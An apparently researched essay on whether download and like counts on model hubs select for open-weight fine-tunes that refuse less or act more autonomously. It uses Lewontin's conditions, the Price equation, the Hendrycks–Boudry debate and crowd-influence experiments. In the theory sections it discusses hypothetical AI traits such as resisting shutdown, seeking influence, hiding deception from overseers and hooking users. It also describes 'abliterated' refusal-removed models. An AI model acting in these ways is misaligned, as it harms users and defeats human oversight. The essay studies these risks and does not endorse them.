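# How popularity selects among community fine-tunes of open-weight AI models

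## How derivatives of open-weight models are made, shared and ranked

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and Meta release such models, and many other people then modify them and publish the results. A derivative is any published model made from another. Most derivatives are on model hubs, which are sites for publishing, searching, ranking and downloading models. The main hub is Hugging Face, which had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

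Model hubs rank the models they host, and people choose from the ranked lists. Some of them then build new models on the ones they chose. If users prefer models with a certain trait, and makers build on the models users prefer, that trait may become more common in later models. Selection is a change in how common a trait is that happens because people copy or build on models with the trait more often than models without it. The two traits that matter most here are a lower tendency to refuse requests and a greater tendency to act without human direction.

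### Weights, and what people do to them

A language model consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a long list of numbers, called weights, used in those operations. A program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, in small steps until the output improves. Whatever the model learns in training, such as French grammar or a habit of apologising, is stored in the weights.

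Publishing a model's weights means putting the files up for download. They can take up gigabytes or even terabytes, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA vuole comprare Hugging Face*, and are stored in a repository (the folder for one published model) with configuration files, code and documentation. Users who download an open-weight model have their own copy, over which the developer has no technical control, whereas users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and get text back.

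Open-weight models are not always fully open source, because the developer may keep the training data secret. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They found that in 2025, models without disclosed training data overtook truly open-source models in downloads for the first time. People can usually modify a model without its original training data.

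The developer first produces a base model, which has learned to do little except continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions instead of answering. So the developer trains it further on instructions paired with good answers to produce the instruction-tuned release, which is meant for conversation.

A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on new data, such as a few thousand medical dialogues. Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, so many people instead train an adapter, a small add-on file that works only with the original model. The usual kind leaves a large matrix of weights *W* unchanged and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072, less than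 1% as many.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and needs no further training. A quantized copy stores one model's weights at lower precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the maker has to round the weights. The model usually loses some accuracy but can run on cheaper hardware.

People often combine these methods, for example by quantizing a merge of fine-tunes, so the links from a base model to its derivatives, and from those to their own derivatives, form a family tree. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the hub builds this tree from the model card, the descriptive page that accompanies each model, where the uploader can name the model's parent. The hub then infers whether the relation is "finetune", "adapter", "merge" or "quantized", unless the uploader specifies it. The tree therefore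 lacks links that uploaders don't record. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to record derivations, among other things, because the hub's metadata often lacks them.

### Refusals and agentic behaviour

Developers train instruction-tuned models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, largely by giving them examples of refusals. The effect of this training is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can train the model further can weaken its refusals, sometimes unintentionally. A company that runs a closed model can add filters on its own servers, but a downloaded copy of an open-weight model runs without them.

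A refusal-removed model is a derivative altered to stop it from refusing requests. Makers advertise such models as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Testers measure the result with a compliance rate, the share of unsafe test requests that a model carries out. Uploaders choose these labels themselves, and a model labeled this way may still refuse many requests.

Agentic behaviour is planning and taking actions over many steps with tools and little human direction. An ordinary chat model asked why a program crashes will suggest a fix, while an agent will open the files, change a line, run the program, read the new error message and try again, perhaps thirty times, before reporting back. Software around the model has to supply the tools and carry out the actions, so a derivative trained for tool use may do nothing agentic in a plain chat window.

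### From release to application

Suppose a company releases an instruction-tuned model called Larch, which has 8 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up about 16 gigabytes. The company uploads them, writes a model card and chooses a licence.

A hobbyist who writes interactive fiction downloads Larch, trains it on a few thousand stories and publishes the fine-tune as Larch-Tales. She names Larch as the base model, and the hub links the two pages. The training may also have made the model more likely to go along with grim plots. She may mention this change on the model card, or she may not know about it.

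Next, a user who mostly compresses other people's models converts Larch-Tales to 4 bits per weight, which shrinks it to a little over 4 gigabytes, small enough for many laptops. He puts the quantized copies in a repository of his own, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests, to help users with limited computing power.

Intermediaries of this sort account for a large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues describe them as a new layer between the creators of base models and the end users. One such account, lmstudio-community, drew 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026, lists another, Unsloth, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, after Alibaba's Qwen models and Google.

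A student now installs a common local runtime, such as Ollama or LM Studio, which loads the weights and runs the model on her own machine. She downloads the 4-bit Larch-Tales because it fits in her laptop's memory. She likes it, so she builds a storytelling application on top of the runtime and gives it to her friends. They type into a chat window and may never learn about Larch, the hobbyist or the compressor.

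Each person in this chain chose on different grounds. Perhaps the hobbyist wanted good prose and the compressor wanted a model that was already popular, while the student needed a file that would fit on her hardware. Her download counted toward the compressor's repository and not the hobbyist's, although the hobbyist had changed the model's character. Longpre and colleagues note that a download can be credited either to the model the user fetched or to the base model at the root, and they consider both methods valid. Neither is quite right for a question about traits, since a trait may have been introduced in a model between those two.

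### What a user sees before choosing

Hugging Face's main list of models, *Models*, is sorted by "Trending" by default. Each row shows the account and model name, usually the task and size, the date of the last update, and two unlabelled figures, evidently downloads and likes. On 28 October 2026 the list showed 30 models per page and ended at page 100, so someone browsing without a filter or search term could reach 3,000 of the 3,192,960 models, fewer than one in a thousand.

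Users can also search the list or narrow it by task, size, language, licence or local runtime. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) records the addition in May 2026 of a "Base only" switch, which hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized copy, and in June of a filter for models that fit the user's own hardware. The sort order still determines which of the remaining models appear first.

Hugging Face's download count covers the last 30 days, according to a reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics*, and all-time downloads are a separate field. An October 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the server counts every request for certain files, by default a small configuration file, including requests that check the file without fetching it. For GGUF, a file format common among local runtimes, every file counts, so a person who copies a whole repository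 adds a download for each version in it. The hub also counts repeat downloads by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, so a test server that reloads a model every night can add as many downloads in a month as thirty people who each download it once.

Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM, a program for serving models, automatically downloads an old model called OPT-125M for its own software tests, although hardly anyone uses that model. To correct for this, they counted one download per user per day and, for many analyses, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. The public counter has no such correction. AI agents also make requests, and Hugging Face's *agent usage*, a dataset on such traffic, reports that the total is growing. Even when a person downloads a model, it may be because it is easy to run. Willison (2023), in *All models on Hugging Face,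 sorted by downloads*, suggested that the ranking is a reasonably good guide to which models are easiest to get running on one's own computer.

Likes are closer to an opinion, because a user clicks to show approval, and they add up over the repository's life. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared downloads and likes across 66,909 models and found a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. A model can therefore rank high on one measure and low on the other.

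The hub's formula for "Trending" is unclear. In the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, the person who replied guessed that it is not public. The ranking cannot be based only on total downloads and likes, because on 28 October 2026 the model in first place had about 14,000 downloads and 1,110 likes, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B was ninth with 7.5 million downloads and 18,600 likes. Recent attention of some kind presumably counts for a lot.

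The user reaches the model card only after clicking on a row. The card shows the model's tags, licence and base model, along with any test results the uploader added. Uploaders can invent their own tags, and one standard tag, for content unsuitable for some audiences, triggers a warning that visitors have to click through. Users browsing the list therefore see the popularity figures before the description, though they see both before downloading. That order matters for cumulative advantage, in which popular things become more popular because they are more visible. But users who follow a link from a forum or type a model's name into a runtime may never see the list.

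The list has no column for compliance rate or agentic behaviour. A user who cares about either has to rely on the name, tags and model card, which all come from the uploader, or test the model themselves.

### How many there are

Wu and colleagues counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, of which more than 730,000 were less than six months old. By late October there were 3,192,960, a net gain of over 2,000 a day. These totals exceed the number of distinct language models because they include image, speech and other models, and because one model may appear many times at different precisions.

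A single model family can have more than 100,000 derivatives. Constellation Research reports 151,448 for Qwen in the summer of 2026, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, puts the total above 170,000 by the start of December.

Most repositories get very little attention. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, gives the hub's own figure that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Likes are even rarer. After Wu and colleagues excluded recent and very small repositories, only 66,909 of the remaining 967,002, about 7%, had at least two likes.

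### Made, popular, and popular because of the trait

With this many models, it is easy to confuse three claims. The first is that people make many models with a given trait, which a count of repositories can establish if the labels are accurate. The second is that those models are popular, which requires data on downloads or likes, with the problems described above. The third, and the one that matters for selection, is that the models are popular because of the trait. Neither repository counts nor popularity figures can establish this alone.

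The trending list of 28 October 2026 had thirty models on its first page, and the makers of four of them advertised the removal of refusals in the model's name. Download figures for those four ran from about 9,000 to about 2.2 million, so some models of this kind were popular that month. But all four names also carried a label for lower precision or for a file format that local runtimes read, and all four models came from well-known Alibaba or DeepSeek releases. The people who downloaded them may have wanted a model that does not refuse, but they may also have wanted a smaller file or the newest DeepSeek model in any available form.

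One of the four was a GGUF copy of a recent DeepSeek model, with about 27,000 downloads. On the same page, another account's GGUF copy of that model, with nothing in its name about refusals, had 1.38 million, about fifty times as many. This gap doesn't show that the trait fails to attract downloads, because the second copy's listed size was about a quarter of the first's, so far more people could have run it. Isolating the trait's effect would require two copies that match in parent, size, format and date and differ only in whether they refuse, or an experiment in which people choose between them.

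## Theory: when popularity amounts to selection

Even a reliable user preference for fine-tunes that refuse less will make later models refuse less only if people build on the models they prefer and the new models keep the trait. Evolutionary biologists have studied the general form of this problem for decades, and their methods also apply to traits that aren't passed on through genes.

### Lewontin's conditions

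In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote them in *The Selfish Machine?* as follows: individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

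Models on hubs vary in many ways. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, used metadata and model cards to trace how traits pass between related models and mutate. But popularity can select for a trait only if that trait varies. If every derivative of Larch, the imaginary model from the previous section, refused exactly 80% of unsafe requests, differences in popularity could not change the average refusal rate.

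Derivatives have heredity because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, as formally defined in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). Before the first training step, the child is identical to the parent, and training it on a few thousand stories will usually leave most of its abilities unchanged. Heredity can still fail for a single trait. For example, the same training might weaken a model's refusals without affecting its French.

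Lewontin's 1970 wording requires parents and offspring to resemble each other in reproductive success, not just in other traits. On a hub, this would mean that models with many derivatives tend to have derivatives that also have many. Good weights could explain such a pattern, but so could a famous name, because a user who searches for "DeepSeek" will find the derivatives along with the parent.

Models differ greatly in downloads and derivatives, so differential reproduction is easy to find. Lewontin's condition also requires these differences in success to correlate with differences in the trait.

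Hubs therefore meet the conditions at least in outline, but Boudry and Friederich stress that populations can meet them to very different degrees. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which compares populations on several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how far an individual's success depends on its own characteristics rather than on accident. Hubs may score low on the second of these. If a model gains derivatives mostly because it reached the trending page on a quiet day, the hub has variation, heredity and unequal reproduction but very little selection for anything in the weights.

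### Four meanings of reproduction

The test also depends on what counts as reproduction. One candidate is the download, which copies a file exactly. Describing the history of web browsers in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) says that tabs and pop-up blockers attracted users to Chrome, and he counts their downloads as a form of propagation. But most downloaded copies of a model presumably leave no descendants, because the user never publishes anything made from them.

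Publishing a derivative with changed behaviour, such as a fine-tune or a merge, is closer to biological reproduction. The offspring resembles its parent, differs from it a little and can have offspring of its own. However, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their heritage. If people who build on refusal-removed models are less likely than others to name the parent, the hub's records will understate how often those models reproduce. A merge has two or more parents, so a count of offspring has to credit each parent with a fraction of the child.

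Quantized copies are also derivatives, but they are worth counting separately because they behave almost like their parent models. One person can publish a dozen in an afternoon, each at a different level of precision, so their number depends heavily on the habits of a few intermediaries.

Finally, reproduction could mean running instances, the copies loaded in memory and answering requests at a given moment. This count matters most for what people encounter, since one download may serve a whole company while another is never opened. But the hub's counter records only the download, and outsiders can't see what happens to the file afterwards.

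### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price derived while working on the genetics of populations, divides any change in the average of a trait into two parts. Let *z* be a model's refusal rate and *w* the number of its offspring, in whichever sense of offspring one has chosen. A bar marks an average over the parents, E also means an average over the parents, and Δz is the difference between a parent's refusal rate and the average rate of its offspring. The change in the mean from parents to offspring is then

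Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Each parent contributes *w* offspring with an average refusal rate of z + Δz, so the mean among all offspring is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the parents' mean, z̄, gives [E(wz)/w̄ − z̄] + E(w·Δz)/w̄. The bracketed term equals Cov(w, z)/w̄, so the change in the mean is Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between number of offspring and refusals. It is positive if models that refuse more tend to have more offspring, negative if they tend to have fewer, and zero if the two have no linear relationship. Dividing it by the average number of offspring gives the part of the change due to selection. The other term, transmission bias, averages the changes between parents and their offspring, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. It can be large even when every model has the same number of offspring.

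In an invented example, a hub has ten models. Eight are ordinary fine-tunes that refuse 80% of unsafe requests, and each has one derivative. The other two are refusal-removed models that refuse 5%, and each has four derivatives. The mean refusal rate starts at 65%, and the models average 1.6 derivatives each.

If every derivative behaves exactly like its parent, the next generation has eight models at 80% and eight at 5%, for a mean of 42.5%. The equation gives the same answer. E(wz) is 68 and w̄ times z̄ is 104, so the covariance is −36. Dividing by w̄, which is 1.6, gives −22.5, so selection lowers the mean by 22.5 points. Suppose instead that training lowers the refusal rate of each derivative of an ordinary fine-tune by 10 points, while the derivatives of the refusal-removed models stay at 5%. The average of w·Δz over the ten parents is then −8, and dividing by 1.6 gives −5, so transmission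 lowers the mean by another 5 points, to 37.5%.

The same ten models can give a different answer under each meaning of reproduction. The table uses invented counts and leaves out transmission bias.

| Offspring counted | Per ordinary fine-tune | Per refusal-removed model | Effect of selection | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 points | 65% |
| Derivatives | 1 | 4 | −22.5 points | 42.5% |
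| Quantized copies | 3 | 6 | −10 points | 55% |
| Running instances | 350 | 100 | +10 points | 75% |

These numbers could easily occur together. Perhaps hobbyists like to build on the refusal-removed models, while companies run the ordinary ones on hundreds of servers. Refusals would then become rarer among new models but more common among the models that answer people's questions. A researcher with only download counts would report no selection.

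The equation is true by arithmetic, whatever causes the covariance. *From episodes to populations* describes the Price covariance as diagnostic, meaning that it indicates evolution is in progress but does not produce it. In the invented case, the two refusal-removed models might also be the only two that fit on a laptop. If makers chose parent models entirely by file size, the selection term would still be −22.5 points.

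The equation in this form also does not account for models without a parent in the population. When a company uploads a new base model and its instruction-tuned release, the hub's average refusal rate can jump without any selection or transmission, much as migrants can change the average height of a town.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applied Lewontin's conditions to AI development as a whole, and mainly to future agents more capable than those of 2023. He claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and states that hold back for safety lose out to competitors. He also claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

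He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. He stresses that this requires no intention, just as a liver fluke has no plan when it drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a cow will eat the ant. The traits he expects to spread include being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off and gaining influence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and describes one result of competition as "survival of the most addictive".

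One step in Hendrycks's argument applies well to model hubs. He compares an agent whose instructions forbid breaking the law with one whose instructions forbid only getting caught. He expects the second agent generally to do better because it has more options. A model that refuses less likewise has more options than the original. If removing refusals did not harm the model's other abilities, most users would have no reason to prefer the original. The exceptions are users who want refusals, such as schools and companies with customer-facing chatbots.

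Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection matters, and writes that anyone who thinks it is weak has to argue that AI systems adapt slowly, that there are few different ones and that they hardly compete. The first two claims are hard to defend on a large and fast-growing hub. The third is more plausible because hobbyists, though they compete for attention, do not go bankrupt when nobody downloads their models.

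### Is the variation too well designed?

Biological mutations are mostly small and occur without regard to their usefulness, whereas people who modify models usually know roughly what they want. Boudry and Friederich argue that this makes AI development a poor example of Darwinian evolution, because engineers can take large leaps and borrow ideas from unrelated lineages. The more they borrow, the more tangled the lines of descent become, and the less natural selection explains.

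Lewontin's conditions do not depend on where variation comes from, as Boudry and Friederich also say. Breeders can select among plants whether they irradiated the seeds or edited the genes. So designed variation does not rule out selection, but it offers another explanation for the same trend. When someone removes the refusals from Larch, the refusal rate might fall from 80% to 5% in the new model. That fall belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation because it happens between parent and child. If hundreds of people do the same thing to hundreds of ordinary models, the average refusal rate will drop even if nobody builds on the results and none of them becomes popular.

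A trait can also spread through borrowed training data. Two hobbyists might train unrelated models on the same collection of stories, and both models might come to refuse fewer requests. Neither model descends from the other, so the trait did not spread through the popularity of a parent.

### Breeders and their purposes

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks shows AI undergoes natural selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent does the choosing. They contrast blind selection with domestication, such as that of dogs. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing animals that attacked people or preventing them from reproducing. This process meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet its results are the opposite of selfish. *The Evolutionary Origin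 of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic, with no desire to dominate.

Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix. He argues that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development is effectively natural selection. This reply is more convincing for companies than for hobbyists. A company that deploys a slower agent than its rivals may lose customers, but the author of Larch-Tales loses very little by choosing a cautious parent model.

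The dispute turned to open-weight models in 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their criticism of the domestication argument, which is that when copying is easy and many users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". He replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without coordinating, and the breeds diverged because those people wanted different things. By the same reasoning, users with different tastes should make it less likely that one type of AI takes over.

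Boudry's reply works only for traits on which users' tastes differ. A crime novelist, a security researcher and a teenager may otherwise want different things from a model, but all three may dislike refusals. Their choices would then consistently favor models that refuse less, but no other trait.

Whether AI becomes selfish is a separate question from whether it refuses less. A model without refusals does what its user asks, which makes it about as domesticated as a model can be. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe", and give the example of dogs that people bred to be vicious. Their objection weakens the prediction of power-hungry AI, but users could still select against refusals in open-weight models. Users could also select for agents that ask for permission less often, if they prefer agents that finish the job.

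Hubs fit neither category well. A person usually decides to make each derivative, as in breeding, but nobody controls reproduction as a whole, and the original developer cannot recall the weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but argue that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds.

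### Old models do not die

Boudry and Friederich note that high birth rates and high death rates fuel natural selection in nature. A model hub gains new models but seldom loses old ones, because makers rarely need to delete anything. An old model that refuses 80% of unsafe requests can therefore stay online beside the newest one, which refuses 5%.

Keeping old models in the population slows selection but does not stop it. In the invented case, suppose the ten parents stay alongside their sixteen derivatives. Each parent's count rises by one because the parent itself is now included. This leaves the covariance at −36 but raises the average count from 1.6 to 2.6, so selection lowers the trait's average by 13.8 points instead of 22.5. The old models dilute the change less as the number of derivatives grows.

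Some theorists think births are not necessary either. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* reports simulations in which populations evolve although their members never reproduce, so long as interactions with the environment affect which variants remain. On a hub, the scarce resource is attention. A model that has dropped out of every list and every runtime's menu is still available, but it is effectively extinct for most users.

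### From behaviour to goals

Users see what a model writes and what it does with its tools, but not any goals it may have. A goal here means an outcome the model steers toward in many different situations, including ones its users never set up. A popular model spreads everything in its weights, so goals could spread too, but only under a specific condition.

Let *B* be some behaviour that users can see and *G* the strength of some goal. Suppose each extra unit of *B* brings a model *b* more offspring, and that all other influences on its success have nothing to do with *G*. Then

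Cov(w, G) = b·Cov(B, G)

If the goal and the visible behaviour are uncorrelated, the right-hand side is zero, so popularity cannot select for the goal, no matter how strongly users reward the behaviour.

Two derivatives of Larch might both carry out nearly every request, even though training has taught one to do what the user wants and the other to keep the conversation going for as long as possible. For weeks their answers may be equally good, and users will have no reason to prefer either. If the second model's habit of ending on a tempting question then makes people come back more often, its goal will spread, though no user chose it. If the habit annoys people, the goal will become less common.

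*AI and Evolution* argues that because people judge AI systems by their results, they will copy the most effective ones even if those use harmful or illegal methods, as long as nobody notices. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders who evaluate a complex system can test only its outward behaviour, and may miss a catastrophic failure that occurs very rarely.

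Boudry and Friederich answer that a system that hides its selfishness in order to survive selection must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to explain. For selection to create the trait, each generation would have to be slightly more deceptive than the last, without leading its makers to select against it. Boudry adds that AI companies retrain models when they find deception. Hobbyists have fewer resources for retraining, so this part of the answer is weaker on a hub. The charge of circularity still seems right, and it leaves open only the possibility that some makers introduce a hidden trait by accident and popularity then spreads it.

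So a fall in refusal rates would be poor evidence that models are becoming more inclined to seek power. Download records can't establish that refusing less and seeking power are linked in the weights, so someone would have to test the models themselves.

### Correlated traits and hitchhiking

A trait can spread because it accompanies another trait that people want. This routinely happens in domestication, which *Getting Back to Nature* describes as a mixture of deliberate selection and the unintended effects of human propagation.

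Two traits may be correlated because the same training changes both. Training a model on examples of an assistant that never declines a request might also make it less likely to correct its user's mistakes. If so, fine-tuning a different parent model on similar examples would produce the same pair of traits, and selection for one would also make the other more common, regardless of the parent model.

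Hitchhiking is more accidental. In genetics, a neutral mutation can become common because it lies near a useful one on the same chromosome. A fine-tune passes on all its weights at once, so nearly any of its traits can hitchhike. Suppose the first person to compress a much-awaited model enough to run on a laptop also removes its refusals. Thousands of people download the file for its size, and some build on it. Refusals become rarer in that model family, although nobody chose the file for its lack of them. Once somebody publishes an equally small file with the refusals intact, the version without them should lose its advantage.

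Comparing unrelated families helps to tell these apart, because a correlation that comes from training should recur in most of them, while a hitchhiking trait will be common in one family and absent or even reversed in another. Cautious behaviour can also hitchhike, for instance when a company's well-made release happens to refuse many requests.

### What the rival accounts predict

Suppose refusal rates among a hub's derivatives fall over a year. Selection, transmission bias, cumulative advantage and chance could each have caused the fall, alone or together, but we would expect each to leave different patterns in the rest of the records.

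If users select for low refusal, then among otherwise matched copies, the one that refuses less should get more downloads and more derivatives. This advantage should persist when the site hides all popularity figures, and it should appear in most families. It should also be larger among people who often run into refusals, such as crime novelists, than among people who only want help learning French.

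Under transmission bias, the important difference is between parent and child models. Derivatives should refuse less than their parents even when the parents are obscure, and refusal rates would keep falling even if makers chose parent models at random. Researchers can test this using family trees that include measured refusal rates, without download data.

Cumulative advantage predicts large differences in popularity between nearly identical models. The copy that reaches the trending page first should keep its lead over an equally good rival, and a different copy might lead if the year were rerun. Hiding the popularity figures should shrink the gaps, a prediction researchers have tested in experiments on crowds. Cumulative advantage does not inherently favor any trait, so refusal-removed models should be more popular than other fine-tunes in some model families and less popular in others.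 However, it can turn a slight preference among early users into an enormous lead.

Chance produces swings in no consistent direction, and these get smaller as the number of independent choices grows. How much they shrink depends on whether makers can see each other's choices. In the invented case, the two refusal-removed models had 8 of the 16 derivatives. If 16 makers had each picked one of the ten models at random, those two would have received 8 or more about 0.7% of the time, so luck would seem an unlikely explanation. The figure rises to about 6% if the makers still don't care about refusals but each in turn favours models that others have already built on, with a probability proportional to one plus the number of existing derivatives.

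Standard statistical tests assume that people choose independently, so they will exaggerate the evidence for selection on any site that displays popularity. Comparing many separate families is safer than counting derivatives within one, because a lucky start for a model in the Qwen family does little to help a model in the DeepSeek family.

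## Crowd experiments: how visible popularity changes choice

On a live site, good products and lucky ones both end up near the top, so popularity records alone can't show whether people copied each other. Experimenters can test this by hiding the popularity figures from some people or by falsifying them.

### The music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. The bands were so obscure that neither a student-radio DJ nor a music editor recognised any of them. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults.

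The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times each song had been downloaded so far in their own world. Every count started at zero, and nobody could see another world's counts. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, the experiment in effect ran the same market eight times, which is impossible with a real market. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition, so quality here means appeal to this audience when nobody could copy anyone else.

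They ran the experiment twice. The first time, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid, shuffled for each visitor, so the download count was the only clue to a song's popularity. The second time, with 7,192 people, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column sorted by downloads, much like a model hub's ranked list.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, the average difference in market share between two songs, scaled so that 0 means all songs are equally popular and 1 means maximum inequality. In both experiments, inequality was higher in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and the sorted column increased it further. The difference between the conditions was significant at the 1% level in the first experiment and the 0.1% level in the second.

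To measure unpredictability, the researchers averaged the difference in each song's market share between every pair of worlds. Luck alone would produce some difference, especially as each world in the first experiment had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. So they also split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves. The worlds differed from each other more than the halves did, and the gap was again larger with the sorted column.

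Songs with more appeal did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Ranks were least predictable for songs of middling quality, while market shares were least predictable for the best songs, since a song near the top could win narrowly in one world and by a huge margin in another.

The comparison between the grid and the sorted column is weaker evidence than the comparison between worlds, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two layouts. The grid group was 36% female and the column group 74%, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. The column also changed two things at once, making popular songs easier to identify and placing them nearer the top of the page.

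### False rankings

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity can become real. In a music market with 12,207 participants, they reversed the order of the songs' popularity figures for some people, so that the most downloaded song appeared the least downloaded.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity. The inversion also reduced total downloads, perhaps because visitors tried the songs at the top, disliked them and left.

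An economic model in *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods* may explain why the best songs recover. In the model, customers must inspect a product before buying it, and they use earlier purchases to decide what is worth inspecting. In the long run, either almost nobody inspects a good product, which the paper calls a bad herd, or enough people inspect it for its quality to become known. Bad herds are less likely for better products. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a recovery can then reinforce itself, as people who choose the best option over the popular one give later arrivals a reason to do the same.

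### One extra vote

*Social influence bias* (2013), by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, reports an experiment on a real news-discussion site, which they could not name for legal reasons. They randomly gave some new comments one up-vote, gave others one down-vote and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* puts the largest group, the comments left alone, at 95,290, so about 6,000 received an artificial vote. Users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times, according to UPI (2013).

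The first person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. MIT News reports that these comments were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. Artificial down-votes attracted more down-votes but also up-votes from people who disagreed, and the two effects cancelled out. Taylor (2013) explains in a blog post, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the extra votes drew attention to the comments but did not noticeably change the kinds of people who voted. At least some of the effect therefore came from people changing their opinions.

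The up-votes had this effect for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those about IT, economics or general news. The IT result may be the most relevant to model hubs, where many users have technical skills.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Reddit ranks posts and comments by score, whereas the earlier site ordered comments by time, so an extra vote on Reddit could also move an item up the page. A single up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and its chance of reaching 2,000 points by about 25%. Up-votes did not produce a similar gain for comments. Down-votes lowered the final scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues saw. Perhaps a down-voted comment on Reddit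 sinks below the others, so fewer people see it and can vote it back up.

### Bought stars and inflated downloads

Hanson and Putler (1996), in *Hits and misses*, tested whether inflated download counts affect which software people choose. They matched pairs of programs on a large commercial online service, then raised the download count of one program in each pair by downloading it repeatedly. Subscribers then downloaded the inflated programs substantially more often. An observational study, *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet*, also found that the number of users choosing a program rose or fell sharply when its download rank changed.

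Two recent experiments on software had a different result. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, started with 622 new packages for the programming language Python whose code was public on GitHub, a site where developers share software. GitHub users can star a project, much as Hugging Face users can like a model. The researchers picked 100 packages at random and asked people they knew to star them, then bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of these. By the end, the median number of stars was 19 higher than in the control group for packages that received only the acquaintances' stars, and 69 higher for those that also received bought ones. Over the next five months, neither group's median downloads differed significantly from the control group's.

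In the other experiment, they used a script to download 4,814 randomly chosen Python packages 100 times each and compared them with 19,102 others. Again, they detected no further gain in downloads.

Neither experiment rules out an effect on hubs. Shen and Sood deliberately added too few stars to put a project on GitHub's trending page, so they tested the effect of a higher count without the higher position it would bring in a hub's sorted list. The download experiment could rule out only large effects, since its data were consistent with a gain of up to 73% of the average download count. Python's package index doesn't display download counts on its pages, so many users probably never saw the inflated figures.

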